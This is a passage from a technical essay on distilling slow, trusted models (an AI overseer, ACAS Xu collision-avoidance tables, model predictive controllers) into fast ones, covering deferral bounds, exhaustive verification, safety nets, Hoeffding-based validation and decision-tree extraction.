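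If n numbers describe each input, the regret is at most on the order of T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the fraction of steps with a question is at most on the order of T^(−1/(4n+2)). Both approach zero as T grows, but very slowly when n is large.

| Numbers describing each input | Fraction of a billion decisions passed to the mentor | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.001 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 61% | 0.37 |
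| 100 | 95% | 0.90 |

The table again leaves out constants and logarithms. The logarithm of T is about 21, and including it would raise the last two regrets above 1, where the bound is meaningless. Language models typically represent a text with thousands of numbers, so the theorem is mainly useful as evidence that the goal is possible in principle.

### Actions with lasting consequences

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions determine what happens next and that also seek reward. Without a mentor, such an agent cannot be guaranteed to do well. In the paper's example, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent can find out which is which only by trying one.

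The agent's total shortfall is how far its total reward falls below that of a mentor who starts in the same place and acts separately, so an early mistake counts against the agent at every later step. This shortfall is at most T + 1 times the total risk the agent's mistakes would add in the earlier setting. The bound resembles the T² bound for imitation, where one mistake could also spoil all the remaining steps. Here the total risk shrinks as T grows, so the average shortfall per step still approaches zero.

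Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Maintaining the list of policies takes too much computation. The agent must also measure perfectly how similar situations are, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs that nobody yet has.

### The overseer at runtime

For a distilled model, these guarantees require the slow model to remain available at runtime, which Christiano hoped to avoid. As T grows, the slow model handles a shrinking fraction of decisions, but the total number of questions it receives keeps rising.

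Verification could remove this condition. The impossibility theorem applies to an agent that learns about the mentor only by querying it. If the mentor is a slow model with known weights, a verifier can prove facts about its behavior on inputs that nobody has queried. Where the verifier fails, developers still need deferral or an assumption about unfamiliar inputs.

A distilled model might need far less help than the table suggests, because the agent in the theorem starts with no knowledge. Plaut and colleagues expect that initial training data could significantly improve their bounds, but leave this to future work.

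Deferring to the slow model is most expensive when the inputs change. In the example of the obscure programming language, the new customer brings 2.5 million unfamiliar cases a day. Passing them all to the slow model would cost $5 million a day and keep about 3,500 copies of it running around the clock, although both figures should fall as the fast model learns from the answers.

Many other methods for deciding when to defer estimate how often the model and a human expert are right, then defer when the expert seems more likely to be. These estimates come from past cases, so they may be wrong for a new kind of case. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that is cautious about novelty. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a very large loss is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it sees little to gain from trying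 something new and much to lose. A mentor takes over when the agent's predicted value falls below a threshold.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. It also never causes certain kinds of simple, unprecedented event unless a mentor has caused one first. The mentor only needs to know one safe action in each situation and doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one. However, the agent is idealised, and no computer can run it exactly. It must also hand over control at random times to learn from the mentor, although it does this less often over time.

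*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that has no mentor. The agent has a policy that works well on familiar inputs, and it declines to act when an input is too far from them. If the inputs come from one fixed distribution, its average regret per step approaches zero. This approach suits a system that can postpone decisions, but not one that lacks a safe way to do nothing, such as a car in the middle of a junction.

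## Aircraft collision avoidance: a case where every input was checked

Developers need learning theory when they can test a fast model on only a sample of its inputs. In aircraft collision avoidance, the trusted model is a table with a finite number of entries, so engineers can train the fast model on every entry and then check it against them all. They therefore want it to overfit, which would normally be a fault.

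### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which was designed to replace the system airliners use now. Once a second, ACAS Xu selects one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which requires no action; a weak left or right turn, at 1.5 degrees per second; or a strong left or right turn, at 3 degrees per second. The choice depends on seven inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

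Engineers worked out the best advisories in advance. They divided each input's range into steps, which gave a grid of possible situations, or states. They then used dynamic programming, a standard method for planning under uncertainty, to calculate the expected penalty for every advisory in every state, counting both collisions and disruptive alerts. In flight, the system can round the situation to the nearest grid point and pick the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

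The full calculation produces hundreds of gigabytes of numbers (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2016). Even after engineers thinned the grid by a factor of 180, the table had 120 million states and took up more than 2 GB. The certified tables are larger in total. There are five, one for each previous advisory, and each has nearly 90 million states and takes up 944 MB (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, 2026). A recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, 2026).

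The table's size is a bigger problem than its speed, because both tables and networks are easily fast enough for a system that acts once a second. In 2016, a network took 0.32 milliseconds to answer, about 100 times longer than a table lookup. Ten years later, on a desktop computer, Boniol and colleagues found that lookups were slower, averaging 0.12 milliseconds compared with 0.0016 for much smaller networks.

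Christiano's proposal faces two difficulties that ACAS Xu did not. Reading another table entry costs almost nothing, but buying a judgement on each of the 449 million states in the five tables would cost about $900 million at the invented budget's price of $2 each. Its developers also did not have to learn a model of a person's judgement, because the tables come from a mathematical model of flight and a set of penalties that engineers can inspect. ACAS Xu is good evidence about how faithfully a trusted model can be compressed, but not about whether developers could obtain a trustworthy model of an overseer.

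### Forty-five small networks

Julian and colleagues first replaced the table with a single network of about 600,000 parameters, which takes up 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the table's size. Ordinary training brought the network's scores for each advisory close to the table's, but often changed which advisory was best, because the top two can have nearly equal scores. So they increased the penalty for errors that made the best advisory look worse or another one look better. Where the table gives a turn, this raised agreement from 72–74% to 90–94%. Across all states, the network's best advisory differed from the table's in 2.07%.

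In 1.5 million simulated encounters, near mid-air collisions were nevertheless about 18% less likely with the network than with the table. This may be because the network uses exact measurements, while the table rounds them to a grid point. The simulations concentrated on near misses, so the advantage may not extend to ordinary traffic.

A later version uses 45 much smaller networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network takes the remaining five variables as input. These are the collision-avoidance networks used in the verification competitions.

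### Where the networks depart from the table

Boniol and colleagues compared one network for each previous advisory with the certified tables. They separated the states where the table gives "clear of conflict" from those where it gives a turn.

| Previous advisory | Agreement where no turn is needed | Agreement where a turn is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 97.8% | 57.4% |
| Weak left | 96.6% | 70.0% |
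| Weak right | 92.3% | 68.5% |
| Strong left | 98.5% | 59.6% |
| Strong right | 98.2% | 59.9% |

An overall average would hide this. If 95% of states needed no turn, the network in the first row would agree with the table 96% of the time, even though it gives a different advisory in 43% of the states that need a turn. The states that need no turn are easy to learn because they form large, uniform regions. Those that need a turn occupy narrower regions with complicated boundaries.

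Some disagreements are mild, such as a strong left turn in place of a weak one. Others may come from changes to the tables. The certified tables have almost four times as many states as the 2016 table, and the networks date from an early prototype, so the networks probably learned from a different version. But version differences don't fully explain the pattern. Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, trained their own networks and found that agreement fell as the intruder came closer. Within 5,000 feet, only 15% of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict".

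### From a wrong advisory to a collision

One wrong advisory need not cause a collision, because the system chooses again a second later. Researchers therefore have to follow whole encounters to find out whether the 45 networks could steer an aircraft into danger. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) does this under assumptions that favor the networks: the sensors are perfect, the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, and the aircraft obeys every advisory immediately.

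The researchers worked backwards from near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. They divided all such collisions into about 1.27 million groups and rounded the networks' inputs to keep the number of cases finite. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier, ran the networks on those positions, and kept the ones where the resulting advisory led to the collision. They then repeated this step, going back one more second each time. If no positions remain, that group of collisions is impossible. If the search reaches a point where the aircraft are too far apart for the system to be active, they have found a complete route to a collision.

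The search usually found a route to a collision in less than a minute, and the aircraft still collided when Bak and Tran replayed the encounter without rounding. In one case, the slower aircraft was already moving out of the path of a fast intruder approaching from behind, but the networks turned it back into the path.

Random simulation is much worse at finding such cases. Among 1.5 million random encounters at the same altitude, about 17 ended in a near mid-air collision. When the altitudes were converging, the average number of near mid-air collisions was 0.07. In 150 million same-altitude simulations, the aircraft carrying the system never collided while flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

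Bak and Tran could prove safety only for restricted cases. One proof, for an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, took 32 minutes. Another, with the aircraft's speed fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, took about a minute. Both proofs apply to the networks with rounded inputs.

Distillation may not have caused all of these collisions. If a very fast intruder appears at the edge of the system's range, the table might not prevent a collision either. Outside researchers have had trouble checking this, because the developers of the original networks could not release the training data for regulatory reasons.

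### Safety nets

A safety net corrects the network wherever it departs from the table. It stores the table's entries for those places and uses them instead of the network's output. Damour and colleagues built one for ACAS Xu as follows:

1. Divide the inputs into boxes whose edges lie on the table's grid.
2. For each box, list the advisories that the table gives at the corners.
3. Use a verifier to check that the network can't give any other advisory anywhere in the box.
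4. If the check fails, store the box and its table entries.
5. In flight, look for the current situation among the stored boxes first. If it is there, use the table's advisory. Otherwise, run the network.

The result covers every point in a box, including those between grid points. In 87% of the boxes, all corners have the same advisory, so the network must give that advisory. In the others, the network may give any of the advisories found at the corners.

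With all five network inputs, the grid has about 37 billion boxes. Damour and colleagues reduced this to 304,000 by considering only aircraft at the same altitude and fixing the two speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second. They reasoned that these speeds are usually the worst case, because slower aircraft lead to similar decisions, but the proof covers only those speeds. A quick verifier took about 15 minutes for each type of network. Slower, exact verifiers then took 48 to 63 hours on the boxes it left undecided.

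Published sizes for the combined system differ widely. Boniol and colleagues give at least 65 MB, citing a later thesis, while Christensen and colleagues give 122 to 218 MB for the networks in the 2021 study. In the original, the stored boxes take up 974 kB for the existing networks and much less for two newly trained types. The original also gives 150 MB for the 45 networks, which is hard to explain. Each network has about 13,300 parameters, so at four bytes per parameter it needs only 53 kB, and all 45 need 2.4 MB.

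In 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center published safety nets for two simplified, open-source systems related to ACAS X. HCAS gives horizontal advisories and assumes both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. VCAS gives nine vertical advisories, such as "do not climb". The researchers ran the networks at every grid point, rather than verifying boxes, and stored each point where the advisory was wrong.

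| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Even with a poor network, the system can match the table at every grid point, but it has to store more exceptions. Training on the whole grid also simplifies certification. Under European guidance, developers should limit how much worse a learned system performs on new inputs than in training, and here the training data included every grid point.

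The memory saving is less impressive than the published comparison suggests. Christensen and colleagues compare HCAS and VCAS with the full ACAS X, whose table takes at least 4 GiB but covers far more states. The safety nets also reproduce only the advisory that each system's own table chooses, which fits in one byte per grid point. A plain list of advisories would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the safety nets use. Storing the exceptions more compactly could reduce the VCAS safety net's total to an estimated 20 MiB.

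For the full range of situations in the ACAS Xu standard, they estimate about 1.2 billion states for each network, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. If 40 networks still matched 99.65% of those states, there would be 168 million exceptions. Storing the five inputs and the advisory for each exception would take 21 bytes, or 3.5 GB in total.

### Between the grid points

Checking every grid point leaves the situations between grid points unchecked. Christensen and colleagues therefore round each situation to the nearest grid point before they consult the stored exceptions or run the network, so the network receives only inputs they have checked.

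Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, had recommended the same step to make verification easy. They trained two networks on a version of HCAS with variable speeds and put a rounding layer in front of each. Running the larger network on all 860,672 possible inputs took 0.87 seconds, whereas a conventional verifier took 171 seconds to check one property of the same network without rounding. Rounding slowed the network by about 2%. Because the check uses the same program that would run in flight, it also avoids the errors a verifier makes when it treats computer arithmetic as exact.

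But rounding can make the advisory worse. HCAS divides directions into steps of 9 degrees, so the true direction may be up to 4.5 degrees from the nearest grid point. For an intruder 20,000 feet away, that is a sideways distance of almost 1,600 feet, over three times the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision. The exhaustive check shows that the system gives the table's advisory for the rounded situation, but whether that advisory suits the real situation depends on how finely engineers divided the grid.

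The 2021 study uses boxes of inputs instead of rounding, so the network can respond to exact measurements. However, the verifier has to cover infinitely many inputs in each box, which took days even with the speeds fixed.

### An exact copy of the table

Boniol and colleagues compressed the tables into binary decision diagrams instead of networks. A binary decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that merges identical parts. Its size can depend on the order of the questions. For the rule "(x and y) or (y and z)", three questions are enough if y comes first: y, then x, then z if x is false. In the order x, y, z, the diagram needs four because y appears twice.

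They wrote each state as 30 yes-or-no values, or bits, and numbered the steps of each input so that neighbouring steps differ in only one bit. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so this numbering lets more parts of the diagram merge. A program then searched for a good order of questions, which cut one table's diagram from 902,180 questions to 483,638. They then turned the diagrams into ordinary code and tested it against every entry in the tables.

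| Previous advisory | Table | Decision diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 944 MB | 2.7 MB |
| Weak left | 944 MB | 1.8 MB |
| Weak right | 944 MB | 1.8 MB |
| Strong left | 944 MB | 2.8 MB |
| Strong right | 944 MB | 2.8 MB |

The diagrams match the tables in every state, which small networks almost never do. They are smaller than the tables partly because they store only the best advisory and leave out the costs. But Boniol and colleagues estimate that a table without the costs would still take about 94 MB, more than 30 times as much as the largest diagram. On four small computers of the kind used in embedded systems, the diagrams took 3 to 7 microseconds on average, compared with 72 to 514 for the networks.

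Without the costs, however, the diagrams can handle only one intruder. When several aircraft are nearby, ACAS Xu has to combine each advisory's costs across all of them. Storing the costs would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger.

The method works because the inputs form a small grid and large regions of it have the same advisory. The texts a language model judges don't form a comparable grid, so this kind of exact copy is mainly an option for control systems with few inputs.

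### Flaws in the reference tables

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier and used it to test ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Property 5, for example, requires a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. Boniol and colleagues could test the same properties on the reference tables. They combined the diagram of a table with diagrams of the situations a property covers and the advisories it forbids. Any state that belongs to all three is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds.

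Four of the ten properties failed. Properties 1 and 2 each failed on three of the five tables, and properties 5 and 7 on two. Boniol and colleagues looked up the counterexamples in the original tables and confirmed that all were genuine.

The tables don't necessarily contain four dangerous errors. Researchers had tested the properties on only some of the 45 networks, so a failure on one table need not contradict an earlier result. For instance, properties 5 and 7 hold on the table for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict". A property may also be too strict. If the aircraft is already turning right, a weak right turn might be enough to avoid an intruder from the left, but it would violate property 5.

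If a table violates a property, a fast model can't both satisfy the property and agree with the table. Verification can't show which is right, so someone has to examine the counterexample and correct the table or the property. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the ultimate reference for ACAS Xu should be the tables or a set of operational rules. Engineers could at least find these conflicts early by testing the properties on the slow model before they train a fast one.

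The properties people choose to check usually cover only a small part of what a system does. In the version that Jia and Rinard tested, property 9 concerns 60 of the 860,672 states, so a network could satisfy it and give the wrong advisory in all the others. Checking agreement with the table covers every state, but a network that fully agrees with the table also repeats its mistakes. A few independent properties can expose some of those mistakes if the people who write them don't simply copy the table's assumptions.

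Both kinds of check also consider one advisory at a time. When the networks turned an aircraft back into the path of a faster one, the danger came from a series of advisories combined with the movement of both aircraft. Checking the fast model against the table would not reveal such a collision if the table gave the same advisories. To find it, engineers would have to search whole encounters, as Bak and Tran did with the networks.

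## Fast controllers trained from slow optimisers

Many industrial controllers solve a new optimisation problem to choose each action, and the measurements they respond to can take any value in a range. Engineers therefore have no table like ACAS Xu's to check a network against.

### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the system it controls, such as a chemical reactor. It repeats three steps:

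1. Measure the system's current state, for example the reactor's temperature and the concentration of the chemical.
2. Search for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost over a fixed number of future steps (the horizon), while keeping every prediction within set limits.
3. Apply only the first action, discard the rest of the plan and start again.

Engineers can design the optimisation problem so that the controller provably respects the limits and brings the system to its target. They can also prove that if the problem has a solution now, it will still have one at the next step. These proofs make MPC a good slow model, but they depend on how accurately the mathematical model describes the real system.

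The search can take too long for a fast machine or a cheap processor. *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues, 2023) explains that engineers can sometimes solve the problem in advance and store the answers in a table, but the table grows exponentially with the length of the horizon. They can also train a network to imitate the optimiser. Plain imitation loses the proofs, though, and the network's errors can build up over time.

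### Designing the slow controller for an imperfect copy

Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, found a way to keep the proofs. They first designed a slow controller that still works if each of its actions is off by an error of at most a fixed bound η. If a network's action always lies within η of the slow controller's, running the network is the same as running the slow controller with an error it can tolerate, so the proofs also apply to the network.

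The slow controller gets this tolerance by planning within limits that are tighter than the real ones. An error now can push the system further off course later, so the limits tighten along the horizon. Hertneck and colleagues shrink them at step k by the fraction

ε_k = ε(1 − r^k)/(1 − r),

where ε is proportional to η, and r is a number below 1 that describes how quickly the system can recover from a disturbance. In their example, a simulated reactor with a horizon of 180 steps, ε is 0.0022 and r is about 0.9956. The limits are therefore 0.2% tighter one step ahead and 27% tighter at the end of the horizon. Temperature and concentration may really vary by 0.2 either side of their targets, in the model's units, but the last planned state has to be within about 0.145.

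The tolerated error η was 0.0051, or about 0.26% of the range of the coolant flow, which is demanding but achievable. Hertneck and colleagues calculated that an earlier robust design would have tolerated an error of at most 10^−41 in the same example, which no network could meet.

A small network was trained on 1.6 million of the slow optimiser's answers. It chose an action in 3 milliseconds, over 200 times faster than the optimiser, which took 0.71 seconds on average. The optimiser was too slow for the reactor, whose controller has to act every 0.1 seconds.

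### Validation with Hoeffding's inequality

Hertneck and colleagues still had to show that the network stays within η. They tested this from randomly drawn starting states rather than trying to prove it for every state. From each starting state, the network controlled the simulated reactor until the reactor was close to its target, where a simple controller with its own guarantee can take over. They also ran the optimiser at every step, and a trajectory passed only if the two actions never differed by more than η. Whole trajectories can serve as a random sample because they are independent of each other, unlike the steps within a trajectory.

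Let μ be the true probability that a trajectory passes and m the fraction that passes in a sample of p trajectories. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart these are likely to be:

P(|m − μ| ≥ e) ≤ 2·exp(−2pe²).

If developers want confidence 1 − δ, they set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for the margin e:

e = √(ln(2/δ)/(2p)).

With that confidence, μ is at least m − e. In the reactor test, p was 34,980 and δ was 0.01, so e = √(5.30/69,960) = 0.0087. The fraction that passed, m, was 0.9987, so μ was at least about 0.99. Hertneck and colleagues could therefore be 99% confident that the network keeps the slow controller's guarantees from at least 99% of starting states. The network may stay within the real limits even from the remaining 1%, because exceeding η does not necessarily break them.

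Hoeffding's inequality is simple but gives a loose bound when failures are rare. Only about 45 trajectories failed, and an exact calculation from that count would put μ at 99.8% or more. The difference between the methods grows with stricter targets. Showing with 99% confidence that fewer than one trajectory in a million fails takes about 2.6 trillion trajectories without a failure using Hoeffding's inequality, but 4.6 million using the reasoning behind the rule of three.

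The procedure also lets developers enlarge the sample and retest if the first test fails. Strictly, this makes the confidence slightly lower than stated, but the slack in Hoeffding's inequality easily covers the difference here.

The whole process took about 500 hours on a four-core computer. If the trajectories averaged more than 46 steps, validation used more of the optimiser's answers than training did, as Shah expected of a check against a slow overseer.

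### A real robot arm

*Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (Nubert, Köhler and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to a harder case than the reactor with two measurements, a KUKA robot arm that follows a moving target. The network takes 11 numbers as input: the angles and speeds of four joints, and the target's position in space.

The slow controller's tolerance has to cover both the network's error and the model's, because a real arm never moves exactly as its model predicts. Nubert and colleagues found that the model's error reached 0.06 in trial movements, so they cautiously set aside 0.1 of the tolerance for it and left the rest for the network. They also measured the network's error by its effect on the arm's next state instead of by the difference between its action and the slow controller's, which made the test less strict without weakening the guarantee.

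The network computed each action in about 1 millisecond, roughly 200 times faster than the optimiser. The arm responded to a change within 1 to 40 milliseconds under the network, compared with 400 to 800 milliseconds under the optimiser.

The validation was much less successful. Even with 50 million training examples and about 5 million parameters, the network stayed within its share of the tolerance at only about 90% of the sampled points. A trajectory passes only if every point does, so if failures were independent, about 12% of trajectories would pass over 20 steps, or 0.8 seconds. Nubert and colleagues called the result not fully satisfactory and left a guarantee for the robot to future work.

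Nubert and colleagues saw no failures in their reported experiments with the network, although it sometimes exceeded the acceleration limits, mainly because of noisy measurements. The slow controller has the stronger record, with thousands of runs in which the arm never came close to hitting an obstacle. The network also had an easier task, because the researchers trained it only to keep the arm from hitting itself.

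### Building the error bound into training

Sampling can't rule out a large error at some untested state. Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, derive a bound that holds at every state. It uses the Lipschitz constant of each controller, which is the fastest rate at which the controller's action can change as the state changes. If every state lies within a distance h of some training example, then

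error at any state ≤ E + (L_slow + L_fast)·h,

where E is the largest error on the training examples, and L_slow and L_fast are the two Lipschitz constants. To see why, move from any state to the nearest training example. The slow controller's action changes by at most L_slow·h and the network's by at most L_fast·h, and at the example itself they differ by at most E.

Developers can choose an acceptable error and calculate how closely to space the training examples. If the slow controller's guarantees still hold with that much error, they also apply to the network, with no validation needed after training. But the slow controller must have a Lipschitz constant, which some nonlinear optimisers lack because they jump from one action to another. The number of examples also rises steeply with the number of inputs. Halving the spacing takes four times as many examples for two inputs and about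 2,000 times as many for the robot arm's 11.

To reduce the number, Alsmeier and colleagues trained a network to match both the slow controller's actions and how those actions change with the state. They tested it on a simulated pendulum that the controller has to swing upright and balance. The largest error on the training examples was 1.8, compared with 3.2 under ordinary training, and the Lipschitz constant was 208, compared with 384.

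The resulting bound is still far from practical. With the improved network's figures, developers would need at least 11 million training examples to guarantee an error of at most 2 newton metres, about a fifth of the largest torque that gravity exerts on this pendulum. Alsmeier and colleagues used 350. They also gave the slow controller no tolerance for error in this test. Both networks balanced the pendulum, but the ordinary one broke the set limits at 46.5% of time steps and the improved one at 39.6%.

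### An impact wrench at 1,000 decisions a second

An impact wrench tightens bolts by striking them up to 40 times a second. Badly timed blows waste energy, wear out the tool and expose its user to harmful vibration. In *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool*, Benazet, Ricca and colleagues (2025) wanted a controller that adjusts the motor every millisecond. The optimiser took 116 milliseconds on average, even on a desktop computer. A network trained to imitate it took 0.24 milliseconds on the same machine, and 1.64 at worst. In a hardware test, the network made 1,000 decisions a second on a small embedded processor.

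They validated the network on 35,000 simulated trajectories, and 97.99% stayed within 2% of the optimiser's output throughout. Hoeffding's inequality again gives a margin of 0.87 percentage points, so they could be 99% confident that at least 97.1% of trajectories would stay within that limit.

This is weaker than the reactor's guarantee, even apart from the lower percentage. Benazet and colleagues didn't design the slow controller to tolerate a 2% error. They also let it exceed the limits on the hammer's movement, with a penalty, so that the optimisation problem always has a solution. The validation therefore shows that the network is a close copy of the optimiser, but not that a trajectory within 2% is safe.

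In a simulation of 40 blows, the optimiser and the network both kept the hammer within its limits, while a standard speed controller repeatedly exceeded them. On the real wrench, the angle at impact settled at about 0.16 radians instead of the intended 0.2, probably because the model used in training didn't quite match the tool. A perfect copy of the optimiser would presumably have had the same fault. The hardware test was also too gentle to be much evidence about safety, since even the standard controller stayed within the limits.

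| System | Inputs to the network | Time for the optimiser | Time for the network | Agreement with the optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor | 2 | 710 ms | 3 ms | 99.87% of trajectories within the tolerated error |
| Robot arm | 11 | about 200 ms | about 1 ms | About 90% of sampled points within the tolerated error |
| Impact wrench | 6 | 116 ms | 0.24 ms | 97.99% of trajectories within 2% |

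### Checking each action at runtime

Gonzalez Arango and colleagues also describe a method, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2020, that checks every action as the controller runs. The method uses two trained networks. One proposes a plan, and the other solves a related problem, called the dual, whose answer is a lower bound on the objective (the quantity to be minimised) for any plan. If the proposed plan meets the constraints and its objective value is close to the bound, it must be nearly the best possible, whatever errors the networks make elsewhere. If the check fails, a backup controller takes over.

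This made a vehicle controller ten times faster. But the controller looked only three steps ahead, and even then the second network had to produce 36 numbers. Gonzalez Arango and colleagues doubt that the method would work for larger problems. An overseer's judgement also has no obvious dual, because the lower limit exists only when "best" means minimising a known cost.

### Decision trees that a solver can check

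Distillation can also make a controller easier to verify, even if the original was already fast. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) distils a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward) into a decision tree. Its algorithm, VIPER, extends DAgger by giving more weight to situations where the worst action would lose a lot of reward.

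Bastani and colleagues show why this matters with a small example in which the student with higher fidelity to the teacher performs far worse. An agent can walk left or right along a line. The teacher walks left and, at one spot, steps down to collect a reward of T. A student that always walks left agrees with the teacher everywhere on its route except that spot, so it earns nothing. Another student always walks right and disagrees with the teacher at almost every step, but it reaches a different reward only slightly smaller than T.

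The weighting also gives smaller trees. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while plain DAgger needed 7,967.

Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that a 31-node decision tree never misses the ball in a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. They wrote the rules of the game and the tree as one logical formula, then used a solver to search for a starting position in the upper half of the screen from which the ball does not return there within 40 steps. If none exists, the same argument applies after every return, so checking 40 steps covers a game of any length.

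The solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it, although the tree had scored perfectly in test games. The original network didn't make this mistake, so distillation had introduced it, but nobody could rule out other mistakes in the network. Bastani and colleagues corrected the mistake by adding one node to the tree, then proved that the corrected tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

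They could prove this because they knew the game's exact rules. They didn't have the rules of the original Pong in a usable form, so they could prove only that small changes to five specific situations would not alter the tree's action. In another task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, they used an approximate model of the motion to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten steps.

Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that a controller brings the pole and cart to rest at a target position. Neither the tree nor its teacher had this property, because the teacher was rewarded only for keeping the pole from falling. They had to replace the teacher with a classical controller designed to be stable, and a tree distilled from that controller was provably stable, at least close to the target.

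### Small abstract models

For many tasks, nobody has an exact model of the environment. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) describes a way to learn one while distilling the policy. An encoder sorts real situations into a limited number of abstract states (512 for the pole and cart, 16,384 for a simulated moon landing). The method also learns how likely each abstract state is to lead to each other one, and trains a new policy that acts on the abstract states. Because the model is small and finite, a program can calculate the probability that the new policy fails within the model.

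The result applies to the new policy, not to the teacher, and it is useful only if the abstract model resembles the real environment. Delgrange and colleagues bound the difference in behaviour, averaged over the situations the new policy visits, by

(R + γP)/(1 − γ).

R is the average error in the predicted reward, and P measures the average error in the predicted next state. The discount factor γ, set to 0.99, reduces the weight of later events, so a failure 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

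They estimated R and P from samples with a stated confidence. For the pole and cart, R was 0.005 and P was 0.40, which makes the bound about 40. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so this bound gives no information about the real risk of failure. At γ = 0.99, P would have to be below about 0.01 for the bound to be informative, and the lowest value in their five tasks was 0.13. The 3% failure probability calculated for the pole and cart therefore holds for the abstract model but is only a plausible estimate for the real task.

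A second bound limits how much the new policy's performance can differ when it starts from two real situations that share the same abstract state. The bound is weaker for situations the policy visits less often, so it offers the least protection against rare catastrophes.

### Slack in the teacher

The slow controller's guarantee also held for the reactor's network because the slow controller had enough margin to tolerate the network's errors. Christiano had hoped for such a margin in 2018, and Hertneck and colleagues created it deliberately by changing the slow controller before they trained the network to imitate it.

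Slack makes the teacher plan more cautiously than the real limits require, and if developers ask for too much of it, the teacher may have no acceptable plan left.

### What an overseer's judgements would need

To use this method on an overseer, developers would need a measure of distance between outputs that reflects how much a difference matters. This is easy when the output is a quantity. If a drug pump's fast controller can be wrong by up to 1%, a slow model could approve a dose of 50 mg only if every dose from 49.5 to 50.5 mg is acceptable. It is much harder for text. Dropping "not" from "do not restart the pump" reverses the instruction, while a complete rewording may change nothing important. Developers might use a learned measure of similarity in meaning, but they would have to trust that measure too.

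The slow model would also have to recommend an action only if all similar actions were acceptable. To do this, it would need to locate the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable actions, or at least detect when an action is far from it. Some tasks can't meet this requirement because any change to a correct output makes it wrong, as with a password or the account number for a payment.

The proof for the reactor also assumes that the system can recover from small disturbances, which is why the planning limits tighten by 27% rather than indefinitely. An agent editing a draft can correct a mistake at the next step, but it can't undo publishing a secret or deleting the only copy of a file. Developers would have to prevent the fast model from taking irreversible actions or pass those actions to the slow model.

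Finally, validation needs realistic episodes drawn at random, with the slow model judging every step. At an invented price of $2 a judgement, 35,000 episodes of 50 decisions each would cost $3.5 million, but cost may not be the main obstacle. The result would apply only to episodes like those in the sample, and it would be far too weak where errors could be catastrophic. The deployed system makes 50 million decisions a day, or a million episodes, and a guarantee as strong as the reactor's would allow 10,000 of those episodes to exceed the tolerated error every day.

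## Experiments on what a student network keeps and loses

Engineers who distil a controller can state how large an error the system tolerates and test whether the network stays within that limit. No comparable limit exists for image classifiers or language models, so researchers run controlled experiments, training students under varied conditions and comparing them with their teachers.

### Agreement with the teacher

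In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested whether a student with enough capacity and data would make the same predictions as its teacher. They gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, so the teacher's own weights would have made it a perfect copy.

On an easy task, distillation worked as expected. A small teacher learned to read handwritten digits from 200 examples and got about 85% of test digits right. The student trained on the teacher's answers to as many as 760,000 images. It gave the same answer as the teacher on over 99% of test digits, so it must have copied nearly all of the teacher's mistakes.

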